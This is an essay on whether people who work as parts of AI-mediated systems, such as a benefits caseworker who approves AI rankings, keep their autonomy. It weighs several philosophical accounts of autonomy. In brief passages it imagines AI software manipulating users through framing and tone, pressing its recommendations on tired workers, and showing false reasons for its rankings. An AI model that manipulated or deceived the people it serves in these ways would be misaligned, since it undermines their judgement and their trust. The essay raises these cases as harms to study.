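# Human autonomy inside AI-mediated systems: whether people who work as parts of them can still govern themselves

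## What autonomy is and how a person becomes part of an AI-mediated system

Autonomy is self-government, which for a person means deciding and acting by their own values and judgements. The word comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law or rule). *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) recounts that Greek political philosophers used it to describe city-states that determined their own affairs. Philosophers now apply it mainly to individuals, and the idea that individual autonomy is a basic moral and political value is modern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, last revised in 2025) places it at the centre of Immanuel Kant's ethics and John Stuart Mill's liberalism. On many views, autonomy is part of why we hold adults responsible for what they do, and why others may not run their lives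 for them, even out of kindness.

An AI-mediated system is an arrangement of people, software and rules in which AI shapes what people see, choose or do. Examples include a hospital where an alert prompts clinicians to check a patient for sepsis, and an office where an employee corrects a first draft written by a language model. Both examples come from *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), which notes that research on AI and autonomy has mostly looked at people subject to decisions, such as job candidates and prisoners seeking parole. The paper looks instead at people who make decisions with the software's help. Any loss of autonomy is easier to miss in their case because they are still formally in charge.

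### Machine autonomy, freedom and the feeling of control

Engineers use "autonomy" in a different sense, functional autonomy, which is the ability of a machine or animal to operate without outside control. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, ascribe it to bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) applies this sense to AI agents, software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It treats an agent as more autonomous the less its design requires a user to be involved.

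A driverless taxi has a good deal of functional autonomy. The rider names a destination, and the vehicle handles everything in between, including split-second decisions that leave no time to consult anyone. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a taxi would be useless if its rider had to specify every manoeuvre. But the rider chose the destination, and Laitinen and Sahlgren see this kind of choice as the difference between people and machines. People can weigh whether a new goal is worth having, while animals and machines get their basic ends from instinct or from programmers. That may not hold for every future machine. The Noema essay *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes engineers working towards machines with "intrinsic objectives". Even so, a machine can gain functional autonomy without making the person using it less self-governing. The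 taxi rider gives up steering, which she probably did not value, but still decides where to go.

Freedom, in the sense of having options, is closer to autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes freedom as being able to act, without constraints and perhaps with the resources to succeed, whereas autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the action are the person's own. A shopper who faces forty insurance policies on a comparison site and buys the first one for no reason has plenty of options but has not governed her choice. Laitinen and Sahlgren likewise treat arbitrary choice and blind deference to authority as uses of freedom that are not exercises of autonomy. They also hold that a person with no meaningful alternatives lacks something autonomy needs, so having some options is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient.

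Feeling in control is also different from being autonomous, because the feeling can be wrong. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI with humanlike manners, describes how software could use framing, the order of options, a warm tone and gentle repetition until one course of action feels like the user's own idea. The user would then consent sincerely, so surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, according to the paper. It does not establish how often this happens. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human–computer interaction, also lists the manipulation of perceived autonomy as a separate concern.

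Feeling in control still matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes in its chapter on autonomy that self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, stresses people's sense of ownership over their actions. But if an employer surveys its staff and they report feeling in control, their answers don't show whether they actually are.

### Competence, authenticity and independence

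Self-government has three conditions. The first is competence, the ability to understand, judge and act well enough to pursue what one values. A pensioner may be sure she wants safe savings, but if she cannot understand a fund's statement of charges, she lacks the competence to decide whether to invest in that fund.

Authenticity is the condition that the values a person acts on are their own and not the product of distortion. A student who wants to be a surgeon because a teacher inspired her may well have an authentic ambition. If her parents hid every other career from her, the ambition's authenticity is doubtful. Influence alone doesn't make a value inauthentic, since everyone's values come from somewhere, but it is hard to tell ordinary influence from distortion.

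Independence means that nobody else can override or punish a person's choices at will. A tenant may know what is wrong with the boiler and want it fixed, but still keep quiet because the landlord can evict her for complaining.

Philosophers usually pair competence with authenticity, and Buijsman and colleagues build on that pair. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, instead pairs authenticity with "agency", the ability to act on one's beliefs and values with meaningful options available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps authenticity and agency, with competence underlying both. Independence is the part of agency that other people control. Some philosophers also use "independence" for freedom from manipulation, which this report places under authenticity, and they disagree about whether freedom from other people's power is part of autonomy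 at all. There is no consensus definition of autonomy for people who work with AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as one reason the effects are hard to measure.

A person can meet these conditions in one part of life and fail them in another, so we have to specify which part we mean when we ask whether someone is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general, though some of them cannot control their smoking. Buijsman and colleagues apply this to work, and they do not think every local loss of autonomy matters. In their view, a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have no complaint if she and her AI assistant together write better code than she used to write alone. They worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

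### Three positions in an AI-mediated system

Most people in AI-mediated systems are users whose choices AI shapes, overseers who approve what AI proposes, or workers whom software directs. What a person stands to lose depends on which of these positions they hold.

Personal agents put millions of people in the user's position. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working after the user has closed the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and suggests or completes next steps. In December OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for the user, depending on which accounts she connects. The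 user sets the aim and grants the access. The agent then finds and selects much of what she chooses from. If she asks for a cheap flight and picks one of the three it offers, she has made a choice, but without seeing any flights it left out.

The overseer's position is common in business. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced Presence, which lets companies deploy agents that resolve customers' problems, use company systems, take approved actions and escalate cases (OpenAI, 2026). Somebody at the company has to decide which actions are approved, and somebody has to handle the cases the agents escalate.

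Forms of human oversight differ in what happens when the overseer does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the process to either a gate or a switch. If the person is a gate, the process can't produce a decision without their contribution. If the person is a switch, the process runs without them, but they can stop or redirect it. Baum and Laux place the dividing line between levels 5 and 6 of an established scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. If the human falls asleep, the computer still acts at level 6 but not at level 5. Under either arrangement, they add, effective oversight also requires that the person have the capacity, information and authority to intervene.

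There is less evidence from 2026 about workers directed by software. In March, Noema published an essay titled *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*. A commentary on the essay, published on the blog longform.social, describes a future in which people answer questions, confirm decisions and supply observations while the direction comes from elsewhere. This is a worry about the future, and the commentary gives no count of how many people already work this way.

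*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) compares two ways of organising repairs at an industrial plant where AI looks for anomalies. In the first, the AI drives the workflow and people can only step in occasionally, while in the second, people drive it. The paper describes the second as preferable because it gives people more autonomy. Which arrangement a technician works under depends heavily on how managers organise the work around the AI.

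One person can hold several positions at once, or move from one to another within a minute. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, so a user becomes an overseer whenever a request appears. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is a gate for the first task and a switch for the second. For the third, she can at most adjust the braking settings beforehand.

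### The caseworker

Consider a hypothetical caseworker in a public benefits office. For each application in her queue, an AI system ranks the possible outcomes: grant the claim, ask for more evidence, or refuse. No decision goes out until she approves the top recommendation or overrides it with another outcome, and she has a daily quota of files to clear.

Her job description makes her an overseer. She is also a user, since the ranking affects what she notices in a file, and partly a worker under direction, since the queue and the quota set her pace. Baum and Laux would call her a gate, even on a day when she approves every recommendation without reading a page, because they count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it becomes. The office can truthfully tell an applicant that a human being approved the refusal even if no human being judged the claim.

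She is also a component, meaning a person whose actions are an input or a step in a system whose goal they did not set. Legislators and managers decided the office's purpose, and her approval is one step in carrying it out. Many respected people, such as surgeons and jurors, are components in this sense. Whether someone is a component depends on the system being considered. A person who sends a Dot to book a flight is not a component of that errand, because they set its goal, but they may be a component of the business of the company that runs the agent.

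Some components are also entangled. A person and an AI system are entangled when they shape each other so continuously that their contributions are hard to separate. The idea of continuous mutual shaping comes from *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026). It describes a loop in which people's existing beliefs steer what they ask, the system adapts its answers to those people, and they hand over more of the mental effort, so that some alternatives gradually drop out of consideration. The difficulty of telling who contributed what concerns lawyers in particular, and *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), a paper on copyright, patents and liability, calls it "fundamental unmappability".

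The caseworker may or may not be entangled with the software. After some months, she might start looking first for whatever it tends to rank highly. If the office also retrains the software on her overrides, they influence each other. The influence is one-way if the software never changes in response to her.

How the caseworker forms her view matters a great deal. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist, who reviews the scan and the patient's history alongside the AI's flags, with a surgeon, who sees the organs beneath the tissue through a digital overlay and could not have formed the same judgement without the machine. A caseworker is more like the radiologist if she reads the file before the ranking, but reading the ranking first makes her somewhat more like the surgeon.

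A person's role in a system is what she decides, answers for, may refuse and may change. The job title "caseworker" settles very little of this. May she override a recommendation because it strikes her as unfair, or only when it breaks a rule? If she approves a wrongful refusal, does she answer for it, or does the office or the software's supplier? Can she send back a file that is too complicated for the time allowed? Can she get the quota changed? Lopez-Lopez and colleagues notice a similar gap in the AI's role: people often start using an AI system because it is convenient, without settling whether it is a tool, an adviser or a friend.

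If nobody answers these questions, the caseworker still has to press a button on every file. Default incentives then steer her choices. These are the rewards, penalties and preset options that shape a role when nobody has deliberately set its content. In her office they would include the quota, the order in which the options appear, and whatever her supervisor praises or queries.

Her case raises three questions:

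1. Can a component be autonomous? She did not choose the system's goal, and her work is a step towards it. Perhaps that alone rules out self-government, or perhaps it is the ordinary condition of anyone with a job.

2. Does an unspecified role amount to abdication? She may never have said what she decides and what she would refuse. It needs settling whether she has thereby handed those matters to the default incentives, and whether the fault is hers if nobody ever gave her the chance to say.

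3. Which conditions make autonomy real? An override button is easy to provide. She also has to be able to tell when to press it, to press it for reasons that are her own, and to keep her job afterwards.

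## Which standard of autonomy to judge by

Whether the caseworker governs herself depends partly on what self-government requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Two more invented caseworkers, Joan and Ruth, who use the same software in different offices, help to show where the philosophers' standards differ.

Joan gladly approves every top recommendation because she thinks the software is fairer than she would be. Her training covered dozens of recommendations that appeal tribunals had upheld. She doesn't know that her managers deliberately left out the ones that tribunals had reversed. Her manager can also dismiss, without giving a reason, anyone who overrides the software too often. He has never threatened her, and she has never given him cause to.

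Ruth resents the software, which she thinks reduces applicants to a score. A staff agreement bars managers from penalising anyone who overrides the software, and she does so whenever she has read a file and disagrees. Late in the day, though, she is tired and wants to go home, so she approves some files unread, and she dislikes herself for it.

### Endorsing one's own motives

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as go home. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it,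 but doesn't want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants to resist his craving but takes the drug anyway. The "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whatever he wanted, but that he still takes the drug freely.

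Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, but the idea became a standard way to define autonomy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes autonomy as the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values critically, revise them, and act on the ones endorsed. Gerald Dworkin's account is similar. The resulting test is whether a person, on reflection, wants to be moved by the desire that moves her.

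Joan passes the test because she is happy to be moved by her trust in the software. Ruth passes when concern for an applicant leads her to override the software, but not when tiredness leads her to approve a file she hasn't read. Her resentment of the software doesn't matter, because the test is about her attitude to her own motives, not to her tools.

The best-known objection is that this account leads to a regress. If a first-order desire is Joan's own only because a second-order desire backs it, the second-order desire seems to need backing too, and so on. Frankfurt replies that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a first-order desire. On his view, someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the wish to concentrate on her work needs no higher-order desire to back that want.

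Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, calls this reply arbitrary. Second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict doesn't give any desire special standing. If the decisive commitment is what counts, the distinction between levels is unnecessary. Watson proposes separating what a person wants from what she values, meaning the ends and principles she would defend when calm. He points out that people deciding what to do usually ask which action is worth taking, and seldom ask which of their desires they want to act on. This seems the better account, and it explains Ruth's case more simply, as one in which she thinks she ought to read the file but doesn't.

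Watson's repair doesn't help with manipulation, because people can plant values as well as desires. Joan's managers planted her admiration for the software. Frankfurt would accept cases like hers. In a footnote he supposes that somebody deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and he concludes that this person and the addict may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. He may be right about responsibility, but his view is hard to believe as an account of self-government, because manipulation would stop threatening autonomy once it worked so well that the victim endorsed the result.

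### Asking how the motive arose

*Disputing Autonomy* distinguishes two ways of answering the regress. Frankfurt relies on the structure of a person's will, while Dworkin and John Christman rely on the procedure by which she comes to accept her desires. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman makes a person's history part of the test. She is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would make her disown it. He imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, and who has suppressed the memory. If recovering the memory would make her reject her devotion, her autonomy is in question even before she recovers it.

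The reflection is hypothetical, so a person doesn't need to have done it. But Christman thinks that requiring only the ability to reflect would be too weak, because someone might have that ability, never use it, and go on acting from motives that would appal her if she examined them. She also has to be able to change the traits she rejects, so an unwilling addict who understands his addiction perfectly still doesn't meet the standard.

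The test is her attitude to the trait in light of its history, not her attitude to the history alone. A woman may think her parents were too strict and still be content with the character they gave her. Christman's earlier version, from 1991, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (online 2020), depended on whether the person would have resisted the desire's development if she had paid attention to it. The later version is an improvement, since people are often glad of things they would have resisted at the time. If Joan saw the reversed decisions, she might be furious with her managers and still conclude that the software was more reliable than she was, in which case she would pass. If she stopped trusting the software, she would fail, which would mean that she had not been autonomous in this respect before she found out.

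Manipulators can also tamper with reflection. If Joan's training had taught her to treat every doubt as disloyalty, she might dismiss the news about the reversals. Christman therefore excludes reflection distorted by factors such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that leaves little room to raise questions. This stops the regress, but somebody has to decide what counts as distortion, and Christman admits the condition needs refining because everyone's reflection is distorted to some degree. The condition is easier to apply in an office than to a whole upbringing. Hiding relevant results and punishing questions clearly count as distortion.

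What a person would say on undistorted reflection is good evidence about her values, but it can still be mistaken. Christman discusses Jude, in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who tells himself that he loves his cousin only as a relative, though his jealousy and cold sweats suggest otherwise.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects instead that the threshold is unclear. Christman sometimes requires that a person not be alienated, and sometimes only that they not be deeply alienated. If mild alienation is enough to fail, the test demands too much of ordinary people, but if only deep alienation counts, people with serious inner conflicts will pass. This leaves Ruth's case unclear, because she dislikes her habit of approving files unread but can still say who she is and what she stands for.

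Christman can answer that some inner conflict is normal and even healthy, so a good test should allow for it. That reply is fair for someone with mixed feelings about her career, but it works less well for Ruth, who knows exactly which motive she rejects. Quante suggests treating people as autonomous by default and then looking for particular reasons to doubt it.

### Wanting only what one can get

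Both tests have trouble with adaptive preferences, which a person has adjusted to fit the available options. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. Suppose a caseworker used to ask for time to interview applicants, and her office always refused. After a year she prefers not to meet them. She endorses the preference, and nobody set out to manipulate her. If someone reminded her how it arose, she might say that she had simply learned what the job was.

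Adjusting one's wants to what is possible can't always be wrong, since people who never did so would pine for careers they have no talent for. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, therefore defines the troubling kind of adjustment as unconscious and locates the fault in covert influence. A caseworker has made up her own mind if she weighs the matter and decides to stop asking for interviews, but not if the refusals changed her preference only because she didn't notice their effect. This fits well with Christman's test, because learning the history of a preference would expose a covert influence. But she might not disown the preference after learning its history, so the two philosophers can still disagree about her.

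Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, gives a reason to be cautious about this diagnosis. What looks like a distorted preference is often an accurate judgement about bad options. She cites the philosopher Uma Narayan's example of women who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine that promotes itself on the basis of their visible purity. These women may understand their position better than the outsiders who want to free them. Similarly, a caseworker who says she is happy to approve everything may have correctly judged how her manager treats people who don't. In that case, the problem is the manager's power, and examining her values would miss it.

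### Social conditions as part of autonomy

Marina Oshana includes such facts in the definition of autonomy. On her account, as Khader summarises it, an autonomous person can pursue goals that differ from those of the people who dominate her, has enough options that nobody can force her into caring for others, and has access to a wide range of rights. Oshana compares two women who have come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process. Only one of them could leave. On Oshana's view, we can say that this woman is more autonomous, even though there is no psychological difference between the two.

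Oshana's account is one of several known as "relational autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that feminist philosophers developed these accounts after earlier critics had suspected that the ideal of autonomy required people to reject social relationships. Many relational accounts hold only that other people help or hinder the growth of autonomy. Oshana makes the stronger claim that good social conditions are part of autonomy itself.

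Joan fails this test because her manager can dismiss her at will. Ruth's conditions leave her in charge of her decisions. Oshana also sets psychological requirements in her full account, so she might still share Frankfurt's doubts about the files Ruth doesn't read.

Khader argues that accounts like Oshana's license paternalism. The usual reason for not running other adults' lives is that they are autonomous. If oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, that reason no longer applies to the people others are most inclined to control. An essay in The Philosopher describes the harm that follows when development workers ignore what poor women and girls want. Some programmes, for example, deny microcredit to girls who leave school, although the girls may be leaving because of violence there or because marriage offers more security. In Joan's office, a director who accepted Oshana's verdict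 might take Joan's decisions away from her on the ground that she wasn't really making them.

Khader also thinks these accounts lead to bad advice. Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, whose colleagues take her more seriously if she straightens her hair and is always agreeable. If Lydia acted as though those expectations didn't exist, her career would suffer and the expectations would probably remain. Telling Joan to behave like an autonomous person and start overriding would be unhelpful for the same reason.

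Defenders have several replies to the charge of paternalism. Natalie Stoljar says her view requires giving people opportunities but not forcing them to use any. Khader answers that some opportunities depend on coercion, as the opportunity to avoid rubella depends on compulsory vaccination. Catriona Mackenzie separates self-governance from self-determination and treats opportunities as part of self-determination, so supplying them would not justify overriding someone's will. Khader answers that Mackenzie still has to explain why self-governance should take priority when the two conflict. Oshana accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes needed to preserve a person's autonomy.

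A more promising reply is to separate the condition of being autonomous from the right to have others respect one's decisions. *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a survey of philosophical work on autonomy, draws this distinction, and Laitinen and Sahlgren give a reason for it. They base the right on people's capacities, including those that others have hindered. Otherwise, someone prevented by discrimination from becoming autonomous would have no right to complain about it. On this view, Joan keeps her full right to decide, however bad her conditions are. Khader's charge is a strong objection to concluding that others may decide for her, but it gives us no reason to stop inspecting her manager's powers.

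### Adequate options and other people's power

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), set three conditions for an autonomous life: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. He illustrated inadequate options with two stories. In one, a man has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive, and has only trivial choices, such as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. In the other, a woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so every choice she makes is about staying alive.

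Joan fails on independence, because her managers manipulated her by hiding the reversals. On Christman's test, whether she was autonomous would depend on how she reacted to discovering this. On Raz's, the manipulation counts against her autonomy even if she would forgive it.

The usual worry about Raz is who decides which options are adequate. Raz was a perfectionist, meaning he thought the state should promote sound ideals of how to live. Stoljar (2017) infers that the state has to identify and provide the minimum options citizens need. Citizens might reasonably fear an official list of worthwhile lives. Raz answers that there are many very different good lives, and that the state should be reluctant to force anyone into one because coercion usually blocks a person's other pursuits as well.

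Christman rejects altogether the requirement that an autonomous person have options. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, he thinks some people's commitments define them so completely that they could neither revise them nor make use of alternatives. A nun who cannot imagine leaving her convent may still be living her own life. This is persuasive about a vocation, but few people are that committed to approving an AI system's outputs. If a worker could not have refused, her approval is little evidence of what she thinks.

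Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that a person is free when nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master always lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree because the master could stop him. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper that treats the loss of autonomy to AI as an existential risk, uses the same contrast between the free person and the slave. By Pettit's test, it doesn't matter that Joan's manager has never threatened her. Ruth's manager may have a worse temper, but the staff agreement limits his power over her.

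Critics of Pettit say that only the likelihood of interference matters, so a power that nobody will use does no harm. Pettit replies, convincingly, that people could then make themselves freer by ingratiation. Joan could gain freedom by flattering her manager until he would never consider dismissing her, which sounds more like adapting to his power than escaping it. Pettit's test is narrower than the others, though, because his theory is about freedom, and someone whom nobody dominates can still act on motives she rejects.

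### The verdicts on Joan and Ruth

Raz and Oshana were concerned mainly with whole lives, so applying their tests to one part of a job stretches them somewhat. A caseworker may have very few options at her desk even if she has plenty in the rest of her life.

| Test | Joan, who gladly approves everything | Ruth, who resents the software and can override it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Passes: she wants to act on her trust in the software | Passes on files she reads; fails on files she approves unread |
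| History (Christman) | Depends on whether she would disown her trust after seeing the reversed decisions | Passes on files she reads; unclear on the rest, because her dislike of the habit may not amount to deep alienation |
| Social conditions (Oshana) | Fails: her manager can dismiss her for disagreeing | Passes |
| Abilities, options and independence (Raz) | Fails: her managers manipulated her | Passes |
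| Non-domination (Pettit) | Fails: her manager can punish overrides at will | Passes |

The tests give different verdicts because they depend on different facts. Frankfurt's depends on Joan's present attitudes, which satisfy it, while Pettit's depends on her manager's powers, which she may never have thought about. If she moved to Ruth's office, she would pass Pettit's test at once, without any change in her attitudes, but she would still fail Raz's until somebody showed her the reversed decisions. A shorter queue might stop Ruth approving files unread at five o'clock, but further protection for overrides will not.

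Joan could approve everything and still be autonomous. Prunkl's *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?* describes a busy woman who asks a friend to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he likes. She keeps her autonomy because she delegated the task voluntarily and knew what she was doing. If Joan had seen the software's full record and could safely have refused to rely on it, her reliance might have been just as autonomous. It could still have been wrong, because her decisions affect other people's income and not just her own groceries.

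### Which AI harms each test would reveal

In the paper that pairs authenticity with agency, Prunkl groups the ways AI can damage autonomy by which of the two they threaten. Manipulation, adaptive preferences and deception threaten authenticity. Agency is threatened by losses of opportunity, freedom and competence, and by paternalism, or well-meant interference against a person's will. Prunkl doesn't connect these harms to the five tests, but imagining each harm in the benefits office makes the connections fairly easy to draw.

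| Harm | Example in the office | Tests the caseworker would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The software detects when she is tired and presses its recommendations harder | Raz's; Christman's if she would disown the result |
| Adaptive preferences | The software never suggests an interview, and she stops wanting one | Christman's if she would disown the preference; Raz's and Oshana's if her options are too few |
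| Deception | The software displays false reasons for its ranking | Raz's; Christman's if she would disown the result |
| Lost opportunities | The software gives all the complex files to other staff, so she cannot qualify for promotion | Oshana's; Raz's if too few options remain |
| Lost freedom | The software logs every pause, and managers may use the logs as they please | Pettit's and Oshana's |
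| Lost competence | After years of approving, she can no longer assess a claim | Raz's and Christman's, since both require certain abilities |
| Paternalism | Managers set the software to block her overrides, to spare her the stress of appeals | Pettit's, Oshana's and Raz's |

The table omits the endorsement test because a caseworker could endorse her situation in every row. She would fail the test only if the harm left her at odds with herself. Prunkl's article on delegation mentions one such harm: recommendation algorithms can keep people on a social media platform longer than they would approve of if they thought about it. Someone still scrolling at midnight who wishes she weren't is in the same position as the unwilling addict.

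Prunkl argues that watching how people use a system cannot show whether it undermines their authenticity by manipulating them. Investigators also have to find out whether users stand by their decisions after a chance to reflect. To judge agency, they would also have to read the dismissal rules, since Joan would praise her office if asked.

### A working standard

No single test is adequate for people in AI-mediated systems. With the endorsement test alone, we would overlook what Joan's managers did to her. With Pettit's alone, we would have nothing to say about Ruth's unread files. It makes more sense to combine them under the three conditions of competence, authenticity and independence. A person governs herself in a given part of her role to the extent that:

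1. she has the competence that part requires;
2. she does not reject the motives she acts on, and would not reject them if she learned how she came by them and could think it over without pressure or concealment (authenticity);
3. she has acceptable alternatives, including refusal, and nobody can override or punish her choice at will (independence).

Each condition comes in degrees, and a high score on one doesn't make up for a low score on another. For example, sending Joan on a course doesn't offset her manager's power to dismiss her. Other philosophers have built similar standards. *How Progressive Are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy* (2024) discusses Mackenzie's, which has three dimensions, and Suzy Killmister's, which has four. The article supports these accounts but argues that they neglect what transnational feminists have learned about women in different circumstances. This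 criticism is a reason to ask caseworkers which alternatives they would find acceptable.

Two rules limit how anyone may use the standard. First, following Quante, we should presume that a person is competent and that her values are her own unless there is a specific reason for doubt, such as hidden results or long disuse of a skill. Independence needs no such presumption, because it depends largely on rules and powers that an outsider can examine. Second, in response to Khader, failing a condition gives a person a claim against whoever designed or runs her role, but does not permit anyone to decide for her.

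By this standard Joan lacks independence. Her authenticity is in doubt until she sees the reversed decisions. Her competence is hard to assess, since nobody has seen her disagree with the software. Ruth meets all three conditions for the files she reads. For the files she doesn't read, she fails the authenticity condition because she acts on a motive she rejects.

Most of the philosophers discussed here would reject some part of this standard. Frankfurt would object to considering a motive's history, and Pettit could defend his conception of freedom without any test of authenticity. Raz would say that acceptable alternatives aren't enough and some must be worth choosing. Oshana would want a much wider range of rights and would not forbid paternalism so firmly.

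The hardest disagreement is about whether the standard should include independence. Christman would leave it out, because he thinks people can live by their own values without alternatives. Khader would protect it under the name of opportunity, and Laitinen and Sahlgren would count many of the legal and economic resources behind it as preconditions of autonomy, not parts of it. The reason for keeping independence is practical. If competence and authenticity were enough, an office could meet the standard by hiring only people like Joan and showing them the software's full record. Its staff would be well informed and sincerely happy to comply, but its managers could still dismiss any of them for changing their minds.

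## Whether being part of a larger system rules autonomy out

Joan's office could show her the reversed decisions and end her manager's power to dismiss her at will. She would then come much closer to the standard, but she would still be a component. If that alone rules out self-government, no improvement in her conditions can supply it. The argument for that conclusion goes like this:

1. A person governs herself in a role only if she controls what she does in it.
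2. Every working system has ways of keeping its components' actions in line with its goal. The caseworker's office has the queue, the quota and the supervisor's queries.
3. A system that keeps its components in line controls the outcome.
4. If the system controls the outcome, the component does not control what she does.
5. So nobody governs herself in what she does as a component.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it also applies to jurors, which should make us suspicious of the argument. A court summons jurors, gives them a question and instructs them on the law. It still needs them to reach the verdict themselves, and a judge who fixed the verdict in advance would ruin the trial. So some systems achieve their goals by leaving their parts in control of something. Anyone who defends the argument needs a reason to think juries are an exception.

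### Elements in a machine

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, seems at first to argue that being part of a larger system rules autonomy out. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he wrote that whatever serves as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the machine". He was referring to armies, corporations and government bureaus, which he called machines of flesh and blood.

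Wiener's remark need not apply to every organisation, because the sentence before it concerns those that use people as "cogs and levers and rods" and "not in their full right as responsible human beings". In the first edition, he also protested against a pattern in which all orders come from above and none return. A caseworker who can get the quota changed is not under that kind of one-way control.

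Military engineering from before the Second World War offers a fairly pure example of people working as parts of a system. *Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* (2014), a review of the field's history, describes the T-6, an anti-aircraft system that needed nine operators because each man handled one variable in its calculations. Engineers called these men "manual servomechanisms", after the devices that correct a machine's movements by feedback. Yet designers of such systems also valued people because even an unskilled person could discard corrupted data. A man who discards a bad reading is exercising judgement, though over a very small matter. The review concludes that cybernetic systems reflect the beliefs of the organisations they serve, which suggests that the role of human judgement in a system depends on the people who commission it.

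### Milgram's agentic state

The psychologist Stanley Milgram thought that joining a hierarchy changes a person from within. His 1974 book *Obedience to Authority* describes experiments in which a scientist told volunteers to give a man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. The volunteers had thirty switches, from 15 to 450 volts. At 150 volts the actor demanded to be let out, and at 285 he screamed. Nobody threatened the volunteers, but almost two-thirds continued to 450 volts.

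Milgram's explanation begins with any self-regulating unit, animal or automaton. A unit acting on its own needs internal checks on what it does, and in humans conscience is one of them. Units in a hierarchy cannot coordinate if each keeps applying its own checks to every instruction, so each must cede some local control to the level above. Milgram called the resulting condition in people the "agentic state". "Agentic" here means acting as somebody else's agent, nearly the opposite of what AI companies mean by it. A person in this state sees himself as an instrument of another person's wishes and no longer feels responsible for his actions. In a passage quoted in Watters's *Authoritarianism and the Agentic State (and Andor)*, Milgram allows that the shift involves some free choice but adds that it is "not freely reversible".

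If Milgram was right, he explained why a system's control replaces a person's control over themselves. His finding that people obey has held up reasonably well. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching resource, describes a partial replication in which 70% of participants went past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent condition, a difference that was not statistically significant.

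Milgram's explanation has held up less well. In Scientific American's *How Communities Shape Our Morals*, a columnist who ran his own replication reports that people obeyed "reluctantly and with much moral conflict". Many of Milgram's volunteers also protested and showed signs of stress. People who had handed over their conscience would not have felt this conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* points out that a general tendency to obey also doesn't explain why some volunteers refused and others did not. Its rival explanation is that people harm others because they identify with a group or its cause.

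Even if we accept Milgram's account of coordination, it shows that members must cede some control, but the argument works only if they must cede all of it. The caseworker can accept the office's forms, opening hours and legal rules while still deciding whether an applicant's evidence is good enough.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt rejected the language of obedience altogether. Watters recounts her view that adults who follow orders in a bureaucracy are supporting a common enterprise and can withdraw their support. Arendt was right that people described as cogs still make choices. But if a caseworker can't afford to lose her job and so approves a refusal she thinks is wrong, "support" is a misleading word for her choice, because her manager controls what happens to her if she chooses otherwise.

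### Using a machine and being one of its parts

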